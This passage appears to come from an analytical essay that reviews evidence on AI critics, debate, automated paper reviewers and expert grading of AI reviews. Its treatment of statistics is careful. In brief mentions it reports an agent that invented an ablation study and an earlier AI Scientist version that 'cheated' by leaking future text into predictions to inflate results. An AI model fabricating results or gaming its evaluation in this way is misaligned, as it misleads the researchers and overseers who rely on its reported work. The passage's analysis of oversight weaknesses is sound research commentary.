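CriticGPT also invented bugs. It produced fewer imaginary problems and trivial complaints than ordinary ChatGPT, but many more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high". The more claims a critique contains, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by searching for longer or shorter critiques, but didn't know which balance was best. Teams of a person and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone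 and invented fewer, mostly because the person deleted some of its comments. In a fully automated pipeline, no person removes false complaints, so a writing agent that acts on every complaint will end up changing correct code.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training examples, most of them not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they lowered its rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% seems to apply only to answers it had flagged. But it suggests that the critic found real errors that one human check had missed.

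McAleese and colleagues used short, single-file programs in their tests and didn't investigate bugs spread across many lines. Leaks between training and test data in research code often come from such bugs.

### Discussion until the agents agree

Researchers also use "debate" for a different design, usually called multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds, and then a majority vote decides the final answer. No copy is assigned a side to defend, and there is no judge.

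*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that debate among several instances of a model beat a single instance on six benchmarks of reasoning and factual accuracy. However, the gain could come from having more attempts, since a group produces several answers instead of one.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this by taking a majority vote before any discussion. They used groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for two small open models:

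| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all answers, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All read all answers, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| A central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

No form of discussion that Choi and colleagues tried beat plain voting on average. Discussion did better by a few points on some tasks, such as medical questions with Qwen. Its largest loss was in arithmetic, where five Qwen agents scored 99% by voting and 67% after three rounds of discussion. The researchers report that voting also accounts for most of the gain with a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, though this model is still well short of a frontier model.

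Their explanation is a simple model of how an agent changes its mind. Each agent has a stock of weight divided among the possible answers, and it gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds one unit of weight to that answer. Suppose that all agents start with the same total weight *S* and the same share *p* on the correct answer. An agent that hears *n* answers will on average hear *np* correct ones, so its expected new share is

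$$\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p.$$

For example, take an agent with 10 units of weight, 6 of them on the correct answer, so *p* = 60%. It hears five answers. On average three are correct, which makes its new share 9/15, again 60%. If all five are correct, the share rises to 73%, and if only one is correct, it falls to 47%. Discussion can change an individual agent's share, but the expected share stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

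Voting does help in the same model. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. Discussion can reduce that benefit, because agents that have copied one another are no longer independent. Voting also helps only if the correct answer is initially the most popular one. On a yes-or-no question where each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

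This model assumes that agents count their peers' answers and never weigh the arguments, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. In theory, debate shouldn't work under that condition either. However, Khan and colleagues found that honest debaters had an advantage when they could show the judge verified quotations. Discussion also improved when Choi and colleagues changed the protocol to give correct answers more influence than wrong ones. Discussion may therefore still be useful, but the agents need some way to recognise a correct answer, such as a test they can run.

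The best way to combine answers also seems to vary by task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that requiring agents to reach consensus worked better on knowledge questions, improving performance by 2.8%, while voting worked better on reasoning tasks, improving it by 13.2%. The paper also proposes having every agent draft an answer alone before seeing any others. For a panel of automated reviewers, this would mean recording each reviewer's verdict before the reviewers influence one another.

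### How often models make the same mistakes

Voting improves accuracy only to the extent that the voters' errors are independent. In Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, pooling up to six human verdicts on a question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised it by about four percentage points, and further votes added nothing. People differ more from one another than repeated samples from one model do, which may explain the larger human gain, though Khan and colleagues aren't sure how much of that gain came from differences between the debates.

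Using different models should help, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The restriction to joint mistakes matters because two excellent models will agree on most questions by being right. With four options, two models that picked among the three wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues found that errors are correlated, and substantially more so between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The correlation is also higher between more accurate models.

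Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, raise the same worry about using models to judge other models. As Kim and colleagues explain, Goel's measure of similarity also corrects for accuracy, but it includes agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that models give to each option. Goel and colleagues analysed many pairings of judges and judged models, and paired one judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, with at least 38 models from six developers, including other Gemma models.

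Kim and colleagues note that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so better models may have good reason to agree on them. Choosing the same wrong option on a multiple-choice test also differs from overlooking the same data leak in a paper's code. AI reviewers probably still share mistakes, though, because similar training tends to leave similar gaps in knowledge.

Other things being equal, a reviewer from a different developer than the author's model is the better choice, but a different developer doesn't guarantee independence. The two most accurate reviewers also may not make the best pair. In another invented example, one reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If a second reviewer also misses 20%, and the first misses four fifths of those too, 16% of flaws go undetected by both. If the second reviewer instead misses 40%, but independently of the first, only 8% do. Anyone assembling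 a panel could estimate the overlap by giving candidates the same papers with known flaws and counting the flaws they miss in common.

### A tournament of hypotheses

Models can also debate untested ideas to decide which deserve an experiment. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system, built on Gemini, that proposes research hypotheses to scientists. Some of its agents generate hypotheses and others criticise or refine them. A Ranking agent then runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs through a simulated scientific debate and picks a winner from each pair.

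The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard system, a hypothesis rated *R_A* should beat one rated *R_B* with probability

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

After a match, a hypothesis's rating rises by *K*(1 − *E_A*) if it wins and falls by *K* *E_A* if it loses, where *E_A* is its expected chance of winning and *K* sets the size of the steps. A new hypothesis rated 1,200 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1,400. With *K* = 32, a common choice in chess, it gains about 24 points if it wins and loses about 8 if it doesn't.

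Gottweis and colleagues tracked these ratings over 203 research goals and found that hypotheses from later in a run scored higher than early ones. For 15 harder goals, seven biomedical experts supplied their best guesses. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually got higher ratings than the experts' guesses and the answers of other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. However, R1 and o3-mini-high were competitive while using far less computation.

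But an Elo rating only measures what the judge prefers. Khan and colleagues found that debaters' ratings rose notably when they were allowed longer arguments, because the model judge preferred longer ones. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, and suspected that the judges favoured their own model family. Either bias could favour Co-Scientist, because its later hypotheses have gone through more rounds of refinement and its judge and contestants both run on Gemini. Ding and colleagues report that the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work.

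A comparison judged by independent experts avoids the problem of a Gemini judge. The experts rated hypotheses for 11 biomedical problems without knowing which AI system had produced them, and they gave Co-Scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact. Eleven problems is a small sample, and the error bars show "probable errors", which by convention cover only about half of the likely range. High marks for novelty and impact also don't show that a hypothesis is true.

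Laboratory evidence exists for three problems, and experts were involved in all three:

- For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, the system proposed existing drugs and drug combinations. After experts had narrowed the list, several selectively killed leukaemia cells in vitro at clinically relevant concentrations.
- For liver fibrosis, it proposed new epigenetic targets (mechanisms that switch genes on or off). Experiments in human liver organoids, small lab-grown tissues, showed anti-fibrotic activity and regeneration of liver cells.
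- For antimicrobial resistance, it proposed that certain mobile pieces of bacterial DNA spread between species by using the tails of different viruses. A research group had already discovered this but hadn't published it.

The first two are new measurements, and they are much stronger evidence than any rating, although results in cells and organoids may not hold in patients. The third shows that the system can reach a correct explanation that it couldn't have looked up in the published paper, but the researchers chose the question knowing that it had an answer.

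None of these successes shows that the tournament picks true hypotheses, since the generating agents and the human experts also influenced which hypotheses were tested. To isolate the tournament's contribution, a laboratory would have to test low-ranked hypotheses alongside high-ranked ones. This would take a fair number of experiments. With ten hypotheses in each group, even five successes among the high-ranked and one among the low-ranked could easily be luck (p = 0.14 on Fisher's exact test).

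## Automated reviewers compared with conference decisions

Co-Scientist's tournament had no answer key to show whether its judge picked the right hypotheses. Some conferences publish both their submissions and their decisions, which provide a rough answer key for whole papers. A developer can run an automated reviewer on past submissions and count how often its decisions match the conference's.

The best-known result of this kind comes from The AI Scientist. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, March 2026) reported that the system's Automated Reviewer had a higher F1 score than human reviewers. Sakana AI, which six of the eight authors work for or advise, describes the reviewer as "as reliable as human reviewers" at scoring new AI papers.

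### How the Automated Reviewer works

The reviewer runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and works in five steps:

1. A program extracts the raw text from the paper's PDF.
2. The model receives this text with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and an instruction to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue.
3. It returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and limitations. It also scores soundness, presentation, contribution, overall quality and its own confidence, and gives a preliminary verdict.
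4. The same model repeats this with the same prompt until there are five independent reviews.
5. The model then plays the area chair, the person who at a real conference weighs the reviews of a paper and recommends a decision. It merges the five reviews into a meta-review with a final "accept" or "reject".

The automated reviewer reads only the manuscript. According to the supplement in a longer version of the Nature paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), it sees no experiment logs because human reviewers usually don't either. The reviewer also doesn't search the literature, so it has to judge novelty from what the model learned in training.

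In Yamada and colleagues' tests, using five reviews instead of one raised F1 from 0.62 to 0.66, with margins of roughly ±0.1 on each figure. The extra reviews probably add little, since all five come from the same model with the same prompt.

### The reported scores

Lu and colleagues ran the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and compared its verdicts with the conference's decisions. They first used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, but o4-mini may have seen some of these papers and the decisions on them in training. They then repeated the test on papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

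| | Humans (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The automated reviewer scores higher than human reviewers on F1, about the same on balanced accuracy and lower on plain accuracy. It is also much more lenient, as the last two rows show. It accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, while human reviewers accept 17%, but it rejects far fewer of the papers that ICLR accepted.

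Lu and colleagues give two main arguments that the result is real. First, sampling noise is a poor explanation for the F1 difference. They tested the difference with a bootstrap, which recomputes the scores on thousands of random resamples of the papers, and found a lead of 0.13 on the older papers (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.20) and 0.17 on the newer ones (0.11 to 0.24). Second, the reviewer can't have relied heavily on remembered decisions, because its balanced accuracy fell by only three points after the cutoff.

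Both arguments seem right to me as far as they go, but neither concerns what F1 measures.

 

In August 2024, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a reviewer built on GPT-4o on 500 ICLR papers and called its F1 score of 0.57 "superhuman", compared with 0.49 for human reviewers. In the same test, a reviewer built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.55, also above the human F1, even though it accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

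### Where the human score comes from

The human figures come from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, ran as chairs of NeurIPS 2021. They picked 10% of the submissions at random, made a copy of each, and sent the two copies to separate committees. Each committee had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, and didn't know that the other existed. Leaving out papers that their authors withdrew, 764 papers got two decisions:

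| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejects | 96 | 462 |

Yamada and colleagues treat one committee's decisions as the truth and score the other against them. If A is the truth, B correctly accepts 99 papers, misses 107 and wrongly accepts 96, so

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 99}{2\times 99+107+96}=\frac{198}{401}=0.49.$$

The result is the same if B is the truth, since swapping the committees only swaps the 107 and the 96.

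The human score of 0.49 measures how far two full committees agree, each with several reviews, a reply from the authors and a discussion. It does not show that one person mostly failed to tell good papers from bad ones. Even someone with perfect judgement of research quality would score well below 1 against a committee's decisions, because those decisions depend partly on luck.

The role of luck in conference decisions is fairly well established. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that about half of the papers NeurIPS accepted would change if it reran its review process. A similar NeurIPS experiment in 2014, with 166 papers, got nearly the same result. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compare the 2014 result with a lottery that accepts a quarter of papers, and report that the real committees agreed on twice as many acceptances as the lottery would. One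 committee's decisions therefore predict another's much better than chance, but they are still very noisy.

The automated reviewer and the human committees also judged different papers, from different conferences. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison inexact, but note that no better one is available. ICLR is the only major machine learning conference that publishes all its decisions, and it didn't run the 2021 experiment.

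### The same error rates at the same acceptance rate

One difference between the two sets of papers, the share accepted, affects F1 but is easy to correct for. The share was 27% in the NeurIPS experiment (206 of 764). A baseline that rejects everything was right on 65% of the older ICLR papers and 56% of the newer ones, so ICLR had accepted 35% and 44% of them.

Let *π* be the share of papers the conference accepted, *t* the reviewer's recall (one minus the false negative rate), and *f* the false positive rate. Then

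$$F_1=\frac{2\pi t}{\pi(1+t)+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The next table applies this formula to the published error rates. It includes a reviewer that accepts every paper (*t* = *f* = 1), a baseline missing from the Nature paper's comparison. The top row uses a more recent acceptance rate, from NeurIPS 2025, which accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions.

| Share accepted | Accept everything | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 error rates | Automated Reviewer, 2025 error rates |
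|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5% (NeurIPS 2025) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 27% (NeurIPS 2021 experiment) | 0.42 | **0.49** | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 35% (older ICLR papers) | 0.52 | 0.53 | **0.62** | 0.59 |
| 44% (ICLR 2025 papers) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.69 | **0.67** |

The bold figures are the ones Lu and colleagues published. Each comes from a different row, which makes the human committees look worse than they were. On the older ICLR papers, accepting everything would score 0.52, which is higher than the human score of 0.49.

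Correcting for the human study's acceptance rate shrinks the automated reviewer's lead from 0.13 to 0.05 with its older error rates and from 0.17 to 0.02 with its newer ones. The published confidence intervals extend about 0.07 on either side of the estimated lead. If the corrected leads are similarly uncertain, neither is clearly different from zero.

The table also explains why the published F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.67 after the cutoff, although the reviewer's false positive rate got worse and its false negative rate stayed the same. The later set of papers had a larger share of acceptances. With that share held at 35%, F1 falls from 0.62 to 0.59.

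This correction assumes that error rates stay fixed as the share changes, which is only roughly true, because a less selective conference would have different borderline papers. We can check it against the NeurIPS data, because area chairs had marked some rejected papers as candidates for acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that if the conference had accepted those too, the other committee would have rejected 42.7% of the accepted papers instead of 50.6%. That corresponds to a human F1 of about 0.57 at an acceptance rate of about 40%, excluding withdrawn papers. The formula predicts 0.55 at that rate, which slightly underestimates the human score.

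### Leniency or better judgement?

The rest of the lead comes mostly from accepting more papers. If a reviewer accepts one more paper, and the probability that the conference accepted it is *p*, this adds 2*p* on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. The score therefore rises on average whenever *p* is more than half of the current F1. A reviewer with an F1 of 0.6 can raise its score by accepting any paper with more than a 30% chance of having been accepted by the conference.

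A conference has a limited number of places, so it can't accept as many papers as the Automated Reviewer would. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about 12,900 NeurIPS 2025 submissions for 5,290 places. The human committees in the 2021 experiment had to accept about the same share of papers as was accepted in the decisions they were scored against.

We can roughly separate leniency from judgement with a standard model from signal detection. Imagine that a reviewer gives every paper a noisy score and accepts those above some bar. The scores of accepted and rejected papers form two bell curves with the same spread. The distance between the curves reflects the reviewer's judgement, and the position of the bar reflects its leniency. The published error rates imply these distances:

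| Reviewer | Distance between the curves, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Human committee | 0.90 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 1.08 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 0.90 |

On papers that the model can't have seen, the automated reviewer was as accurate as the human committee, with a balanced accuracy of 0.66 for both. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the rejected papers and about 83% of the accepted ones. The committee would have matched both rates if it had lowered its bar until it accepted 52% of the rejected papers. With samples of this size, though, the comparison could easily miss a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

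The best evidence for the automated reviewer is arguably a result in the supplement rather than its F1. When Yamada and colleagues told the reviewer to reject papers if uncertain, its false positive rate fell to 0.18, almost the same as for humans, and its false negative rate was 0.41, against 0.52 for humans. So at the same level of strictness, this version found more of the accepted papers. The researchers kept the standard prompt, which had a slightly higher F1 (0.62 against 0.61). When told to accept papers if uncertain, the reviewer accepted 88% of those the conference had rejected and still had an F1 of 0.54.

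The margins of error on the strict version are about ±0.1, and the share of accepted papers in that test matches the share among the older papers, so remembered decisions may have helped. Repeating the strict prompt on a few thousand papers from after the cutoff would be more informative than the F1 comparison. Some newer review systems rank papers in pairs to avoid having to choose an acceptance threshold.

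An automated reviewer that could match a full committee's judgement from the text alone, for very little money, would still be a considerable achievement. It would be useful for tasks like warning authors that a draft is unlikely to be accepted.

### Agreement with acceptance is not truth

Whether a paper is accepted is a separate question from whether its findings are true, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that errors rarely decide acceptance. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers. The conference accepted each of these unless the rejecting committee had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. It rejected four papers for this reason, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

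Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the chairs who had handled these papers why the decisions differed. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Other committees disagreed about the value of the contribution. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. An answer key built from conference decisions therefore lists some flawed papers as "accept", and a reviewer that rejects one of them because of its flaw is scored as wrong.

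The key also covers only papers that people wrote, or at least submitted as their own. Rejected human papers and bad agent-written papers probably fail in different ways. People rarely invent an entire ablation study, but Miyai and colleagues saw their writing agent do so repeatedly. The reviewer's false positive rate of around 50% may therefore not hold for agent-written papers. It may be lower for clumsy papers with obvious gaps and higher for fluent papers with fabricated results.

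### The reported rise in paper quality

Lu and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer to measure The AI Scientist's progress. They ran the system with language models released between 2023 and 2025 and had the reviewer score the resulting papers. The scores rose with the model's release date (*R*² = 0.517, *p* < 0.00001). They conclude that better models lead to better papers, and that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable. Sakana AI calls the trend a "scaling law".

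An *R*² of 0.517 means that release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Each point on the chart is an average of only three or six papers. The chart labels 13 points, and a fit to 13 averages with this *R*² would give a *p*-value of about 0.006. The published *p* < 0.00001 therefore presumably comes from treating each paper as a separate data point. Papers from the same model aren't independent evidence about release dates, so the trend is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published *p*-value implies.

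A second chart, which shows scores rising as the system runs more experiments per paper, has a similar problem. Each point represents 30 scores, but the reviewer scored only six papers, five times each. If the five scores for a paper are nearly the same, the real uncertainty is about twice as large as the error bars show.

It is harder to know what the rising scores measure. Newer models do better research, but they also write better prose, draw cleaner figures and tailor papers better to reviewers' preferences. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't easily separate the better research from the better presentation. Yamada and colleagues mention that when an earlier version of the system worked on language modelling, it commonly "cheated" by letting information about future text leak into the model's predictions, which produced impressively good results. A manuscript-only reviewer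 would see those results but not the leak behind them.

Scores from another automated reviewer showed much less improvement. *FARS* (2026) reports that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave 71 papers from the first version of The AI Scientist an average of 2.29 and three papers from the second version an average of 2.40. Three papers are too few to establish much, and this reviewer itself separates accepted from rejected papers only weakly. Human experts rated the FARS system's own papers markedly more strictly than automated review did. If that also holds for The AI Scientist, the absolute scores are too generous, although the trend could still be real.

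To test the trend properly, human experts would have to review papers from old and new models, along with the code and logs, without knowing which model produced which paper. They could then count how many of the main findings hold up.

### The workshop submission

Lu and colleagues did get human reviews for three of the system's papers by submitting them, with the organisers' permission, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper if the researchers hadn't withdrawn it, as they had planned from the start.

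This is better evidence than a simulated review because the reviewers were people and didn't know the source. But the bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If the system's papers had been typical of the workshop's submissions, there was a 97% chance that at least one of the three would have been accepted. One success in three is compatible with underlying success rates from about 1% to 91% (an exact 95% interval). The researchers themselves judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

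People also chose the three papers. Yamada and colleagues report that the system generated 161 ideas, from which the team picked three with topics that fitted the workshop. For those three, the system made 30 attempts at the experiments and 37 write-ups. The team rejected attempts whose code had errors or didn't test the stated hypothesis, and discarded papers with broken citations or figures, but didn't edit the text. As the team points out, the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, but a reader would have had to find them among many worse ones.

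The workshop's reviewers saw only papers that had already passed an artifact-aware check by people, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an automated reviewer did the filtering instead.

The three papers provided a small direct test of the Automated Reviewer. With its standard prompt, it rated all three below the bar for a conference, as the researchers themselves did. After Yamada and colleagues adjusted the prompt for a workshop, it rated one paper above the bar, the same one the human reviewers had favoured. Choosing one of the three at random would have produced the same result a third of the time.

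## Reviews graded by experts and authors

Two reviewers can give a paper the same verdict for different reasons, and some of those reasons may be wrong. Comparing verdicts with conference decisions can't show whether the reasons are right, so several groups have asked people who know the subject to read and grade the reviews.

### 2,960 criticisms of Nature-family papers

In the most detailed study of this kind, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 individual criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted their manuscripts before review, so AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers.

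Three agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each reviewed the papers. They could open supplementary files and figures, run commands and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. About three quarters of the papers came with source code that the agents could also read, so most of the reviews were artifact-aware, unlike those in The AI Scientist, where the reviewer saw only the manuscript.

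An expert in the paper's subfield then answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. Is it correct, meaning that the problem really exists in the paper and the reviewer states it clearly?
2. If it is correct, how significant is it, on a scale from 0 to 2?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, gets a 2 for significance and has enough evidence. Each expert also picked the best and the worst human review of the paper.

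| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three agents were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human (p = 0.009), and the other two were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer. Some of the agents' lead on evidence probably comes from format, because their prompt required quotations for every claim.

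A more serious problem with the 60.0% is that the researchers limited each agent to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers wrote as many as they liked (a median of seven). This favors the AI, because a reviewer who may raise only five points will tend to leave out the trivial ones. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI and argue that averaging within each paper removes the asymmetry, but averaging doesn't remove all of this advantage. Over nearly the same set of papers, the experts gave 544 fully positive ratings to criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 to criticisms from GPT-5.2, so an author would have got about twice as many good criticisms from the best human reviewer, along with more weak ones.

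The experts' overall judgements were consistent with these results. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, and the other two agents' reviews in just under a third. They rated the agents' reviews at least as good as the worst human one in 60% to 73% of cases. So GPT-5.2 was roughly as good as the best of about three *Nature*-family reviewers, which is impressive for a model that several newer ones have since overtaken.

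A later test suggests that the limit of five may not matter much. When the researchers let an agent running on GPT-5.4 raise up to 15 points, 95% of its criticisms were rated fully positive, about the same as with five. But another model graded that test, and it seems to be lenient. It rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, compared with 60% for the human experts.

Kim and colleagues had checked AI graders against the experts beforehand. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, agreed with the experts on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (85.8%). But a grader that called every criticism correct would have done about as well, because the experts themselves called about 89% of the criticisms correct. That share is implied by their rate of agreement and their Cohen's kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

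### The same complaints from different models

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers make the same complaint about the same part of a paper. They used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms and corrected for its error rate on 164 pairs that people had labelled. About 21% of the pairs from two different AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

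That sevenfold difference overstates how much more alike the AI reviewers are. Two reviewers who agree on every point match on 4 of 16 possible pairs (25%) if they list four points each, but on only 9 of 81 (11%) if they list nine. Human lists were about twice as long as AI ones, so pairs of human criticisms would match less often even if people agreed just as much. Multiplying each rate by the average list length gives each AI criticism roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review and each human criticism roughly 0.3 in another human's, so the AI reviewers still overlap about three times as much.

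The study also shows what this repetition costs a panel. One AI reviewer raised 36% of the fully positive criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three together raised 59%. If the three had found these points independently, they would have raised

$$1-(1-0.363)^3=74\%.$$

So the panel missed 41% of the good human criticisms instead of 26%. Its members may share the same errors, or some criticisms may be harder to find, which would make the misses of any group of reviewers overlap, including human reviewers.

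AI reviewers make some valid criticisms that human reviewers miss. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The experts judged 82% of these correct and 48% fully positive, both slightly lower than for criticisms that human reviewers also made.

### What the experts complained about

The experts wrote comments as well as grades, and Kim and colleagues sorted the negative ones into 16 kinds of weakness. Five kinds account for 189 of the 260 comments:

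- The reviewer didn't know what is normal in the field (54 comments).
- It made demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46).
- It said that something was missing when the paper contained it (37).
- The three AI reviewers repeated one another (28).
- The review was vague or wordy and didn't end in a clear request (24).

The particle physics example is typical of the most common complaint. GPT-5.2 criticised a CERN paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the fit. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but said that CERN keeps them internally and doesn't expect authors to release them. The criticism was useless for deciding whether to accept this paper, though it was arguably a fair point about the field.

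AI reviewers can wrongly report that something is missing from a paper. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that a paper on air pollution in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues blame the details lost when agents run out of room for earlier material and summarise it.

The most common praise was for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), followed by reading the source code (28). Reviewing a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared the main equation with the code and found that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had run. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert admitted to not usually reading code because it takes too long. Human reviewers often have access to some of a paper's artifacts but no time to use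 them, so AI reviewers may help most by checking these.

### Claude's reviews against paid human reviews

King and Worthington made a much stronger claim in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (October 2026). They used every eligible submission to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The sample contained 134 human reviews of 124 papers, which ranged from statistical studies to purely qualitative ones. These reviews were probably much better than ordinary ones, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

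Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, with no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for AI and could search the web. GPT-5.5 decided from the paper alone which of seven topics applied, such as methods, theory and framing, and then compared the AI and human reviews on those topics.

Times Higher Education reports that the AI review won every pair when GPT-5.5 judged. When three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs, the AI won 87% of the time. King and Worthington had no obvious motive to favour the AI, since they expected to find a good case for human reviewing and their own service may now have to change because of the result.

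One objection is that a model was judging models. *Is AI review better than human review?*, a 2026 blog post by the bioinformatician Heng Li, points to research suggesting that AI systems think alike. King and Worthington had anticipated this objection, so they used a judge from a different company and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether GPT-5.5 was responding to the writing style. They report that the AI reviews won by every measure they could construct.

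The rewriting test controls for a judge's preference for AI prose, but the judge may also share the reviewer's idea of a good criticism. If GPT-5.5 and Claude both overrate demands for extra robustness checks, rewriting the human reviews won't change the verdict. This worry is realistic because the AI grader in the Nature-family study was far more generous to GPT-5.2 than the experts were.

The editors' verdicts avoid that problem, but Li doubts that editors can judge a review's depth when they haven't read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers. The political scientist Musgrave writes that the judges didn't have the papers at all, so they may have been comparing form instead of scholarship. King and Worthington partly address this by separately checking each review's claims against the manuscript. They found no invented sources in the AI reviews and about a third as many incorrect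 claims as in the human reviews. This check measures accuracy, but not whether a review found the most important points.

The comparison also used only ten pairs. If each of the three editors judged all of them, 87% means 26 wins out of 30. Treating those as 30 independent judgements gives a 95% interval of 69% to 96%. But three opinions about the same pair aren't independent, and if each pair is counted once, nine wins out of ten would give an interval of 56% to almost 100%. So the editors probably did prefer the AI reviews, but ten pairs are too few to show that AI reviews nearly always win.

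Musgrave's other main complaint is about the rubric. A good human reviewer picks out the few things that matter and argues about them, while the judges rewarded coverage of a fixed set of topics. This seems right, although the human reviewers were working under similar rules, since rapidPeer asks them to be comprehensive and not to dwell on whether the paper is good enough for a journal. The experiment may therefore show that AI is better at giving thorough advice on a draft, which is a different job from deciding whether to trust the paper. (Musgrave also had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper. It found that they had overstated their conclusions.)

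### One AI review for each of 22,977 papers

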